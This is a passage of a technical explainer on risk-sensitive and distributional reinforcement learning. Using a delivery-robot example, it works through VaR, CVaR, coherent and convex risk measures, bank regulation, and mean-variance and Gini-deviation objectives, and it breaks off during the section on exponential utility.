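# Risk-sensitive and distributional reinforcement learning for tail risk

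## What is tail risk, and why does maximising the average ignore it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. In its standard form, the agent maximises its average result over many attempts. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning changes this objective to give bad outcomes more weight. In distributional reinforcement learning, a related field, the agent learns the whole probability distribution of its results, including how bad the worst ones are. Both fields are relevant to tail risk, the danger from the worst few outcomes of a distribution, such as a collision on one trip in fifty.

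In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a survey from the perspective of control theory, Wang and Chapman (2021) sort methods into three overlapping paradigms. Risk-neutral methods summarise an uncertain outcome by its average. Worst-case methods summarise it by the most harmful outcome possible within preset limits. Risk-averse methods lie between the two and favour distributions whose shape reduces harm, such as those with a milder tail. Wang and Chapman's main criticism of the risk-neutral approach is that it ignores every feature of the distribution except the mean. This matters for a stormwater system that must not overflow, or a cancer treatment that must spare healthy cells.

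### Markov decision processes, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP), whose theory goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions for each state. A transition law gives the probability of each possible next state. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k.

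A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the most general case the rule can draw on the full history of states and actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state and applies the same rule at every step. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it:

$$G = \sum_{k} \gamma^k \, r(X_k, A_k)$$

where X_k and A_k are the state and the action at step k. Since the transitions are random, so is G, and the same policy can produce quite different returns on two runs from the same starting point. The expected return is the average of G over all the runs that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. The standard problem is to find a policy that makes this average as large as possible.

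The problem has a convenient solution. Under some continuity and compactness assumptions, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, explain, the best achievable expected return V satisfies the Bellman equation. For a finite set of states it reads:

$$V(x) = \max_a \Big\{ r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_y q(y \mid x,a)\, V(y) \Big\}$$

Here q is the transition law. The best average from state x is the reward now plus the discounted average of the best averages from wherever the agent lands next. Dynamic programming solves a long problem in this way, one step at a time. Some stationary policy is then optimal, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it reached its current state. All of this depends on the average of a sum being equal to the sum of the averages, and most measures of tail risk don't add up in that way. In reinforcement learning, the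 agent starts without knowing q and has to learn from experience.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose that a delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. The short route returns 10 on 98% of trips and −200 on the other 2%, when the robot crashes. The long route always returns 5. As an MDP this is about as small as they come, with one decision, two actions and one reward at the end. The expected returns are:

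- short route: 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−200) = 5.8
- long route: 5

An agent that maximises the average takes the short route on every trip. Over the long run, it accepts one crash in every fifty trips for an average gain of 0.8.

The average does include the crash, but only in proportion to its probability. Ordinary trips add 9.8 to the mean and the crash subtracts 4, leaving 5.8. The agent would switch to the long route if the penalty for a crash exceeded 240, or if crashes happened on more than about 2.4% of trips. Below those thresholds, the severity of the crash doesn't affect the choice. A third route that never led to a crash and always returned exactly 5.8 would rank equal to the short one.

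The average is the right target in some settings. If the robot makes 10,000 independent trips and its owner can pay for every crash, the short route earns more in total than the long one with a probability above 99%. Over 1,000 trips, the probability is only about 80%. This argument for the average holds only if crashes are independent and the owner can afford all of them. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) rejected the same appeal to the law of large numbers for investments because the returns from securities are too intercorrelated for diversification to remove all the variance. A fleet of robots running the same software on the same icy morning has much the same problem. Later savings also don't make up for a crash that injures someone.

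People are often risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same mean. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write that most people prefer a sure payment of 50 to a lottery that pays 1,000 with a probability of 5% and otherwise nothing, although both have a mean of 50. The robot would need stronger risk aversion to choose the safe route, because that route has the lower mean.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

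To take account of the tail, the agent needs a number that describes it. The usual starting point is the quantile. The α-quantile of the return is the value that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest; the 50% quantile, for example, is the median. Value at risk (VaR) is another name for this quantile, and α is the risk level. In a tutorial that works with rewards, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, write it as:

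$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup\{\, t : P(X \le t) < \alpha \,\}$$

The symbol "sup" stands for the upper limit of the values t that meet the condition. On the short route, the probability of a return of t or less is zero for t below −200, 2% from −200 up to just under 10, and 100% from 10 upwards. At a risk level of 5%, the VaR is therefore 10, because the probability stays below 5% until t reaches 10. This is the return of an ordinary trip, and the VaR would still be 10 if a crash gave a return of −2,000,000. The long route has a VaR of 5. An agent that maximised VaR at this level would therefore choose the short route by a margin of 5, compared with a margin of only 0.8 if it maximised the average.

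Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It also goes by the names expected shortfall and average value at risk. One general formula averages the VaR over all risk levels up to α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\, du$$

On the short route, the worst 5% of trips consists of all the crashes, which account for 2%, and another 3% of ordinary trips:

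$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{0.02 \times (-200) + 0.03 \times 10}{0.05} = -74$$

The long route's CVaR is 5, since all its trips are alike. An agent that maximises CVaR at 5% takes the long route.

A simpler, widely used formula defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the VaR, but it gives the wrong answer here. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh give it only for atomless distributions, in which no single value has a positive probability. The robot's return has an atom of 98% at the value 10. Every trip returns 10 or less, so the simple formula averages all of them and gives the plain mean, 5.8. The correct calculation takes only as much of the atom as it needs to fill the worst 5%. As *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* puts it, CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at the VaR. The difference matters in practice because models based on scenarios or finite samples always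 produce discrete distributions, the case that *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* treats. An agent's record of past episodes is one such sample.

CVaR is also the answer to a maximisation problem, and that makes it practical to optimise. In terms of returns:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_\eta \Big\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, E\big[(\eta - X)^+\big] \Big\}$$

Here η is a trial threshold, and (η − X)^+ is the amount by which the return falls short of it, or zero if it doesn't. With η = 10 on the short route, only the crashes fall short, by 210 each. The average shortfall is 4.2. Dividing that by 0.05 gives 84, and 10 − 84 is −74 again. A threshold of 0 gives −80, and a threshold of 20 gives −264 because the ordinary trips also fall short. The best threshold is 10, which is the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* presents a method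 for choosing investment portfolios that calculates VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time.

The risk level matters a good deal, as the figures for the two routes show.

| Risk level | VaR, short route | CVaR, short route | CVaR, long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −200 | −200 | 5 |
| 5% | 10 | −74 | 5 |
| 20% | 10 | −11 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 84% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 100% | 10 | 5.8 | 5 |

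CVaR equals the worst case at very low risk levels and the ordinary average at 100%. It changes gradually in between, whereas VaR jumps by 210 as the level passes 2%. The long route has the higher CVaR at every level below 84%, so even mild risk aversion changes the decision in this example.

Petrik and Ghavamzadeh use car insurance to illustrate the difference between VaR and CVaR. The owner of a car worth 10,000 dollars has a 92% chance of no accident, a 7.5% chance of a minor one that costs 2,500 dollars, and a 0.5% chance of a major one that costs the car's full value. Going uninsured costs 237.50 dollars on average. A high-deductible contract raises the average to 272 dollars, so an owner who looks only at the average does not insure. At the 5% level, the uninsured owner's VaR is −2,500 dollars and the CVaR is −3,250. When Petrik and Ghavamzadeh raise the cost of the major accident to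 one million dollars, the VaR stays at −2,500 but the CVaR drops to −102,250.

Signs are a common source of confusion in this literature. Here a higher return is better, VaR and CVaR are values of the return, and a risk-averse agent tries to maximise its CVaR. Work in finance and control often counts losses or costs instead, which reverses the signs. For example, under Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's definitions, the short route has a VaR of −10 and a CVaR of 74, and lower is better. Some writers also write the 5% level used here as its complement, 95%.

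### Chance and ignorance

All these calculations assumed that the 2% crash rate was known. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the environment itself, which no amount of data removes, while epistemic uncertainty is the agent's ignorance of the environment, which more data can reduce. The robot faces aleatoric uncertainty even if it knows the crash rate exactly. If it has to estimate the rate, it also faces epistemic uncertainty, and the estimate is unreliable because crashes are rare. In 50 trips on the short route, there is a 36% chance that no crash occurs. The robot would then have recorded fifty returns of 10, and their mean, VaR and CVaR would all be 10.

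### Origins

The case against relying on the average is much older than reinforcement learning, and most of the tools came from economics and finance. Markowitz objected in 1952 that maximising expected return never gives an investor a reason to prefer a diversified portfolio to every undiversified one. He proposed treating variance as undesirable and weighing it against expected return. Twenty years later, Howard and Matheson brought risk into MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Their agent maximises a certain equivalent, the sure amount that it values as highly as the uncertain reward, under an exponential utility function. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit them with the term "risk-sensitive". Finance meanwhile came to rely on VaR. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties that a measure of risk ought to have. Heath, one of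 the article's four authors, complained in a talk of the same title that using VaR can discourage diversification. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, trace the whole theory of monetary risk measures to the 1999 article. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, brought the subject into the AI safety literature. It lists risk-sensitive criteria first among approaches to safe exploration, the problem of how an agent can learn about its environment without doing serious damage. It mentions optimising the worst case, keeping the probability of very bad performance small, and penalising variance, and reports that nobody had yet tried such methods with deep neural networks.

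## What makes a good measure of risk?

Many formulas can turn a distribution of returns into a single number. In 1999, Artzner and colleagues set out four properties that can help us choose among them, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. They were writing about finance, where, as Föllmer and Weber explain, the risk of a position is the amount of money that someone must add to make it acceptable to a supervisor. Risk can be read the same way for the delivery robot. Its short route has a CVaR of −74 at the 5% level, so adding 74 to every return would bring the CVaR up to zero.

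### The four axioms

Write ρ(X) for the value that a risk measure gives to a random return X, with higher values better.

Monotonicity means that if X is at least as high as Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). Petrik and Ghavamzadeh illustrate it with an insurance contract whose deductible equals the full value of the car. The owner pays a premium and can never claim anything, so no sensible measure should rate the contract above having no insurance. Measures that penalise spread can break this rule. For example, the mean minus two standard deviations ranks a sure return of 0 above a coin toss that pays 10 or 0. The toss can never turn out worse, but its mean and standard deviation are both 5, so it scores −5 while the sure return scores 0.

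Cash invariance means that adding a fixed amount m to every return changes the measure by exactly m, so ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m. This keeps risk in the same units as reward. An actuarial measure from 1868, which Föllmer and Weber credit to K. F. W. Hattendorff, breaks this rule because it averages losses and counts every gain as zero. On the short route it gives 2% of −200, or −4. If every return rises by 10, a crash returns −190 and the measure rises only to −3.8.

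Positive homogeneity means that ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ ≥ 0, so doubling every return doubles the value. This is useful for a learning agent because rescaling the rewards doesn't change which policy ranks highest. The entropic risk measure, which comes from exponential utility, doesn't have this property because the risk aversion it implies increases as the stakes grow.

Subadditivity means that pooling two risks never makes them worse than the two held apart. The name comes from the convention in which ρ is an amount of capital and lower is better, so that ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). For returns the inequality turns round:

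$$\rho(X + Y) \ge \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$$

VaR satisfies the other three axioms and breaks this one.

### How VaR penalises pooling

Suppose two firms each run one robot on the short route, where each robot has an independent 2% chance of crashing. At a risk level of 3%, each firm has a VaR of 10, because the chance of a crash is below 3%. The two values add up to 20. Now suppose the firms merge and combine their returns.

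| Outcome for the merged firm | Probability | Combined return |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 96.04% | 20 |
| One crash | 3.92% | −190 |
| Two crashes | 0.04% | −400 |

The probability of at least one crash, 3.96%, is above the risk level, so the merged firm's VaR is −190 even though the robots are as dangerous as before. A supervisor who relied on VaR would require the merged firm to hold 190 in reserve and the separate firms to hold nothing, so a firm could avoid the requirement by splitting in two.

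By contrast, the merger reduces risk as measured by CVaR. At the same 3% level, CVaR is −130 for each firm, or −260 in total, but about −193 for the merged firm, because the two crashes rarely happen together.

Föllmer and Weber show how to construct such cases in general, using two bad events that are each rare enough to fall under the risk level, although the chance that at least one of them happens is not. They also point out that VaR does not have this problem when the returns are jointly normal and the risk level is at most 50%. The problem appears with skewed distributions, in which most outcomes are fine and a few are terrible, and a measure of tail risk matters most for these distributions.

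### Two formulas for CVaR

CVaR satisfies all four axioms. It can be written as a maximum or as a minimum, and these two formulas help to explain why it is so widely used. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, CVaR is the maximum, over all thresholds η, of η minus 1/α times the average shortfall below η. Raising η by one unit adds 1 to this expression but also deepens the shortfall by one unit in every outcome below η, which subtracts P(X < η)/α. The expression therefore rises while the probability below η is smaller than α and falls once it is larger, so it peaks at the α-quantile, which is the VaR. On the short route at the 5% level, each unit between −200 and 10 adds 1 and subtracts 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The expression equals −200 at η = −200 and rises by 0.6 per unit for 210 units, reaching its maximum, the CVaR of −74, at η = 10. Above 10, every trip falls short of η, and each further unit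 lowers the expression by 19.

The formula is useful because it contains only an ordinary average. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) splits the search for a good policy into two parts: finding the policy with the smallest average shortfall for a fixed threshold, and then finding the best threshold. Over many steps, the agent must also track the reward it has collected so far.

The minimum is the dual formula. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, write it for a finite list of outcomes x_i with probabilities q_i:

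$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\xi} \Big\{ \sum_i \xi_i x_i \;:\; \sum_i \xi_i = 1,\; 0 \le \xi_i \le \frac{q_i}{\alpha} \Big\}$$

The ξ_i are a second set of probabilities that add up to 1, with no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was. CVaR is the lowest average that such a reweighting can produce. At the 5% level the cap is a factor of 20, so the probability of a crash can rise from 2% to 40%. Ordinary trips keep the remaining 60%, and the average is again 0.4 × (−200) + 0.6 × 10 = −74. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore also has some protection against errors in its model's probabilities, provided they are within the cap.

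Under mild technical conditions, every coherent risk measure is the lowest average over some set of probability distributions. For the plain mean, the set contains only the original distribution. For the worst case, it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. This also explains subadditivity. When two risks are pooled, the same distribution must apply to both, but when they are measured separately, each can have the distribution that gives it the lowest average. The pooled value therefore can't be lower than the sum of the separate ones.

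### Spectral risk measures

CVaR at 5% depends only on the worst 5% of outcomes. The robot's long route always returns 5. A third route that returned 5 on the worst 5% of trips and 50 on all the others would have the same CVaR, so an agent maximizing this CVaR would rank the two routes equally.

Spectral risk measures fill this gap by giving every quantile of the return its own weight. Moghimi and Ku, who attribute the idea to Acerbi, define them as:

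$$\mathrm{SRM}_\phi(X) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\, \phi(u)\, du$$

The weight function φ is never negative, averages 1 and never increases as u goes from the worst outcomes to the best. CVaR is the special case in which φ equals 1/α up to the risk level α and zero beyond it. VaR fails the last condition because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones, so the weight increases at that quantile.

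A spectral measure can also be defined as a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different risk levels. The simplest useful mixture combines the mean, which is CVaR at 100%, with CVaR at a low level. With half the weight on the mean and half on CVaR at 5%, the third route scores about 26, the long route 5, and the short route −34. In the robot's original choice, the long route wins once slightly more than 1% of the weight is on CVaR at 5%. A mixture lets the designer make the agent optimize for both ordinary performance and the tail, but the designer then has to justify a whole curve of weights instead of a single risk level.

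### Entropic value at risk

Entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Hau and colleagues credit to Ahmadi-Javid's work of 2012, keeps the idea of reweighting and changes the limit on it. It also has two formulas:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{\beta > 0} \Big\{ -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{E[e^{-\beta X}]}{\alpha} \Big\} = \inf_{\xi} \Big\{ \sum_i \xi_i x_i \;:\; \mathrm{KL}(\xi \,\|\, q) \le \log \frac{1}{\alpha} \Big\}$$

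The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, under the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the factor by which each probability has changed. CVaR limits every factor to 1/α, while EVaR limits only the average logarithm, to log(1/α). Any reweighting that satisfies CVaR's limit also satisfies EVaR's, so EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same risk level.

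The two measures differ most on very rare outcomes. At the 5% level, CVaR can raise the probability of a one-in-a-thousand disaster to 2% at most. EVaR can raise it to about 53% if the other 99.9% of outcomes are all alike. On the short route, where crashes are less rare, the difference is smaller but still large:

| Measure, at the 5% level where one applies | Probability given to a crash | Value of the short route |
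|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 5.8 |
| Half mean, half CVaR | 21% | −34 |
| CVaR | 40% | −74 |
| EVaR | 86.6% | −172 |
| Worst case | 100% | −200 |

EVaR's other formula starts with the entropic risk measure, whose parameter β sets the degree of risk aversion, and subtracts log(1/α)/β. EVaR is the highest value of this difference over all β > 0. If all the returns double, the best β halves and EVaR doubles. The entropic measure lacks this property, called positive homogeneity.

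However, the exponential makes EVaR sensitive to extreme losses. If the loss distribution has a heavier tail than an exponential one, E[e^(−βX)] is infinite for every β and EVaR is minus infinity at any level below 100%. CVaR needs only a finite mean to be finite. When rewards have a lower bound, EVaR is finite too, but it can depend heavily on the estimated probability of an outcome the agent has rarely encountered.

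### Expected shortfall in bank regulation

Bank regulation has tested these ideas in practice on a large scale. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards, which national authorities turn into their own rules, including for how much capital banks must hold against trading losses. These capital requirements used to rest on VaR. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that VaR ignored losses with a probability below 1%, which gave banks an incentive to hold positions with little risk in normal conditions but a great deal in the tail. The revised framework of January 2016 replaced VaR with expected shortfall, the regulators' name for CVaR.

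The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from 1 January 2023, requires banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall (CVaR) every day at the 97.5th percentile of losses, which is a risk level of 2.5% here. Switching from VaR at 1% to CVaR at 2.5% would hardly matter for a normal distribution, since the two lie 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations below the mean. The switch raises capital requirements when the tail is heavier than normal.

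The Committee also requires banks to calibrate expected shortfall to the 12-month period of stress in which their portfolio would have lost the most, and to search for that period at least as far back as 2007. Even a coherent measure would understate the risk if it were applied only to a few calm years.

### The objection to coherence

Positive homogeneity is the most disputed axiom. If a position is acceptable under a coherent measure, it stays acceptable at a million times the size, a property Föllmer and Weber call questionable from a financial point of view. An investor who has to sell a large holding quickly pushes the price down and may lose more than twice as much as on a holding half the size. A firm that can pay for a loss of 200 may go bankrupt from a loss of 400. In such cases, doubling a position should more than double its risk.

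Petrik and Ghavamzadeh defend the axiom by arguing that a risk in euros should equal the same risk in dollars after conversion. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the entropic measure also meets this requirement if we convert its β, which has units of one over money, along with the returns. The objection to the axiom is about doubling the stake, which is different from changing the units.

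Convex risk measures answer the objection. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, Heath, and Föllmer and Schied proposed them independently between 2000 and 2002. They keep monotonicity and cash invariance, and replace the other two axioms with the single requirement that mixing two positions never does worse than the mixture of their values:

$$\rho(\lambda X + (1-\lambda) Y) \ge \lambda \rho(X) + (1-\lambda)\rho(Y), \quad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

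Every coherent measure meets this condition. If doing nothing has a value of zero, and X is treated as an equal mixture of 2X and doing nothing, then the inequality gives ρ(2X) ≤ 2ρ(X). The value of a doubled position is therefore at most twice the original value, and may be far lower.

The entropic risk measure is the standard example of a convex measure that is not coherent. With β = 0.01, it values the short route at −3.4. If every return doubles, so that a trip brings 20 or −400, the value drops to −63.9, more than eighteen times as far below zero. The dual form explains why. Like a coherent measure, a convex measure takes the lowest average return over reweighted distributions, but it adds a penalty to each average that grows with the distribution's distance from the original. A coherent measure only permits a distribution or rules it out. For the entropic measure, the penalty is the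 KL divergence divided by β. At the original stakes, the distribution that gives the minimum has a 14% probability of a crash. At double the stakes, a crash lowers the average enough to outweigh a larger penalty, and the probability rises to 58%. Under CVaR at 5%, it stays at 40% whatever the stakes.

In exchange, the entropic measure is not subadditive. Two independent robots on the short route have a joint value of −6.8, exactly the sum of their separate values, so a merger brings no benefit. If the two robots always crashed together, the joint value would be −63.9, far below that sum, and the merger would look harmful. That makes sense for a firm that could survive one crash but not two at once, and less sense for a large fleet operator with ample reserves.

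Neither set of axioms covers how well a measure can be estimated or checked against data. A measure is elicitable if it is the forecast that minimises some average error score, as the mean minimises the average squared error. VaR is elicitable under the usual conditions, but CVaR is not. The only elicitable coherent measures are expectiles, which balance the average shortfall below a threshold against the average excess above it and give shortfalls more weight. Föllmer and Weber report disagreement over whether testing a risk model requires elicitability. VaR is also robust in the classical sense that a small change in the distribution, even far out in the tail, can't move it much. CVaR isn't, because it is meant to react to the tail. Kou and Peng give up convexity for robustness and return to VaR.

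## What happens if the agent is penalised for variance or given an exponential utility?

Neither Markowitz's variance penalty nor Howard and Matheson's exponential utility gives a coherent risk measure, and both predate the axioms of coherence. Variance is more familiar, but it penalises returns above the mean as well as those below it, and it is hard to optimise over many steps.

### Subtracting the variance

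An agent with a mean-variance objective maximises

$$E[G] - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}(G), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(G) = E\big[(G - E[G])^2\big]$$

where λ ≥ 0 sets the price of variance. On the delivery robot's short route, an ordinary trip returns 4.2 more than the mean of 5.8, and a crash returns 205.8 less. The variance is 0.98 × 4.2² + 0.02 × 205.8², or about 864, and crashes account for 98% of it. The long route has no variance and scores 5, so the robot switches to it once λ exceeds 0.8/864, or about 0.0009.

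This threshold looks tiny because variance is in squared units. If the designer counted the same rewards in cents instead of dollars, the mean would be 100 times as large and the variance 10,000 times as large. The designer would then have to divide λ by 100 to keep the robot's choices the same.

A more serious problem is that a variance penalty punishes unusually high returns as much as unusually low ones. A hypothetical lucky route that returns 1.6 on 98% of trips and 211.6 on the other 2% has the same mean and variance as the short route. A mean-variance agent therefore ranks the two equally for every λ, although the worst return is 1.6 on the lucky route and −200 on the short one.

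The variance penalty can even make the agent turn down a gamble that cannot lose. An even chance of 0 or 100 has a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500, so at λ = 0.05 it scores 50 − 125 = −75. The agent would prefer a sure return of 0, although the gamble never returns less than that. Lowering λ only moves the problem to larger prizes. At λ = 0.0009, the agent would refuse an even chance of 0 or 2,500. The variance penalty therefore violates monotonicity, as the penalty on standard deviation does.

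Penalising variance works well in some settings. If all returns are normally distributed, the mean and variance determine the whole distribution, including the tail. Sometimes uniformity is also a goal in itself. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives the example of a process that deposits material on a surface, where the manufacturer wants a thick coating but also wants all the components to be alike.

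### Why dynamic programming fails

The variance of a fixed policy is easy to calculate. The return from a state is the reward r plus γ times the return G′ from the next state, so G² = r² + 2γrG′ + γ²G′². Averaging both sides gives a recursion for the second moment, U(x) = E[G²], which Petrik and Ghavamzadeh credit to Sobel's work of 1982:

$$U(x) = r(x)^2 + 2\gamma\, r(x) \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, V(y) + \gamma^2 \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, U(y)$$

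Here V is the mean return under the policy, and the variance is U − V². The equations for V and U are linear, so an agent can estimate them from experience with temporal-difference learning. This method moves each estimate a little towards a target built from the observed reward and the estimates for the next state.

Finding the policy with the lowest variance is much harder. Dynamic programming works because a better continuation from a later state never makes an earlier state worse, and variance lacks this property. Suppose that a coin toss sends the robot either to depot A, where it earns 0, or to depot B, where it can choose between a sure 10 and an even chance of 2 or −2. At B, the sure 10 has the lower variance. But measured from the start, it gives a variance of 25, because the robot earns 0 at one depot and 10 at the other. The gamble gives a variance of only 2, because average earnings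 are then 0 at both depots.

The agent also needs to remember how much reward it has collected. In one of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose the opposite and always finish with exactly 1, which an agent that looks only at the current state can't do. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that the same logic can perversely lead an agent that has been unexpectedly lucky to seek losses later to keep the variance small.

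Choosing between actions at random can help too. Suppose that one action gives a reward with a mean and variance of 0, another gives a reward with a mean and variance of 1, and the designer limits the variance to 0.5. An agent that always takes the same action must take the first and earns nothing. If it takes the second action 29% of the time, it earns 0.29 on average and stays within the limit.

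Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that the general problem is NP-hard, even with a complete model of the task. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof uses a task that half of the time ends at once with a total reward of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through n states and at each one chooses whether to gain or lose a given whole number. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, for example, the agent can gain the first two and lose the last. Deciding whether a long list of numbers can be split this way is a classic NP-hard problem, so even deciding whether a zero-variance policy exists is NP-hard.

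Some practical methods remain possible despite this result when all rewards are whole numbers of moderate size. The agent can then include the reward collected so far in its state and track E[G²] instead of the variance. Both E[G] and E[G²] are linear in how often the policy visits each augmented state, so linear programming can handle them. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this to find a policy with a given mean and a limited variance, in time that grows polynomially with the largest reward. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the finite-horizon problem as lacking an efficient solution method.

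### Learning from sampled episodes

Most learning algorithms settle for a local optimum instead. A policy gradient method gives the policy adjustable parameters θ, runs some episodes, and changes θ in the direction that improves the objective. Write ω for the sum, over the steps of an episode, of the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. The gradient of the mean is then E[Gω], which the agent can estimate from a single episode. For the variance, the gradient is

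$$\nabla \mathrm{Var}(G) = E[G^2 \omega] - 2\, E[G]\, E[G\omega]$$

The last term multiplies two averages, and one episode can't provide an unbiased estimate of that product. If the agent used the same episode for both factors, its estimate would be G²ω − 2G·Gω = −G²ω. On average, this is the negative of the second moment's gradient, so an agent trying to reduce its variance would increase the second moment. Double sampling avoids this by using separate sets of episodes for the two averages, but it needs more data for each update.

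Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, avoid double sampling by learning at two speeds. After every episode, the agent quickly updates running estimates of the mean and variance of its return. It changes its policy slowly, so the estimates stay almost up to date with the current policy. Tamar and colleagues proved that the method converges to a local optimum of an objective that penalises variance above a chosen limit.

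Tamar and colleagues compared objectives for an investor who can hold a safe liquid asset or a riskier one that may default and can't be sold before it matures. Maximising the mean gave a risky policy with higher gains than the policy under a variance limit. They also tried maximising the Sharpe ratio, which divides the mean by the standard deviation, and the resulting policy almost never bought the riskier asset. They found this surprising and suggested that using other risk measures might be wiser.

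The squared return in the gradient also makes learning unstable, because large returns produce much larger gradient estimates. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, point out that shrinking all the rewards doesn't solve this, because it changes the balance between mean and variance and may change which policy is best.

### Per-step variance and Gini deviation

One way round these difficulties is to penalise the variance of single rewards instead of the variance of the whole return. Take all the rewards that a policy collects, weight them by how often they occur and by the discount, and call their variance Var(R). It sets an upper limit on the variance of the return:

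$$\mathrm{Var}(G) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The advantage of penalising the variance of per-step rewards is that standard algorithms can optimise the objective. If y is the current policy's average reward per step and λ is the weight on the penalty, the agent replaces each reward r with r − λr² + 2λry, trains on the new rewards as if it were risk-neutral, and then updates y.

However, per-step variance can be large even when nothing is uncertain. Luo and colleagues describe a maze in which each step gives a reward of −1 and the exit gives a fixed positive reward. On a safe path, the return has no variance whatever the exit reward is, yet raising that reward from 10 to 20 raises the per-step variance from 10 to about 36. The modified reward for reaching the exit can also be negative. With λ = 0.1 and an average reward of −1 early in training, an exit reward of 20 becomes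 20 − 40 − 4 = −24, while the modified reward for an ordinary step is −0.9, so the agent learns to avoid the exit.

Luo and colleagues propose Gini deviation instead, which is half the average gap between two independent draws of the return:

$$D(G) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, E\,|G_1 - G_2|$$

Variance has the same form, except that the gap is squared. Without the square, doubling the rewards doubles the deviation, and very large returns have less influence on the gradient than they do with variance. D is 4.1 for the short route, so the robot switches to the long route when λ exceeds about 0.19.

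Gini deviation is also closer to the coherent measures than variance is. Luo and colleagues write it as a weighted average of quantiles, and in terms of VaR the objective becomes

$$E[G] - \lambda D(G) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\, (1 + \lambda - 2\lambda u)\, du$$

For λ up to 1, the weights are never negative and fall steadily from the worst outcomes to the best, so the Gini-penalised mean is a spectral risk measure and satisfies all four axioms. At λ = 1 it equals the average of the worse of two independent trips, which is 1.7 for the short route. For λ above 1, the best outcomes receive negative weights and monotonicity fails again. Even at λ = 1, the worst outcomes count for at most twice their probability, compared with 20 times for CVaR at 5%, so a Gini penalty can't give strong protection against a rare disaster while the measure remains coherent.

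To use the Gini method, the agent runs a batch of episodes, sorts their returns and treats them as estimates of the quantiles. Luo and colleagues tested the method in a maze whose shorter path crosses a square with a random reward of −15, −1 or 13. With an exit prize of 20, the policy gradient method with double sampling did well. With a prize of 40, it and two other methods based on total variance did worse, and the per-step method failed to find the safe path. The Gini method still worked. In a simulated moon landing where one side of the pad gave a noisy bonus, the variance-based methods failed to learn a reasonable policy. The Gini method got about as much reward as a risk-neutral agent while landing more often on the other side.

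These experiments show that the method is easier to train, but they barely test tail risk. The random reward in the maze is symmetric and the noise in the landing task is normally distributed, so an agent that avoids them is avoiding spread in general. None of the tests includes a disaster as rare and lopsided as the robot's crash. The Gini method also needs several episodes for each update, which Luo and colleagues list as its main limitation.

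### Exponential utility

A utility function assigns a value to each return, and a risk-averse agent has one that flattens as returns rise, so that a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. The exponential utility is u(x) = −e^(−βx), with β > 0. Its certainty equivalent is the sure return c that has the same utility as the gamble. Setting e^(−βc) equal to E[e^(−βG)] and solving for c gives the entropic risk measure:

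$$\rho_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log E\big[e^{-\beta G}\big]$$

As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary mean, and as β grows without limit it approaches the worst case. A series expansion shows what lies in between:

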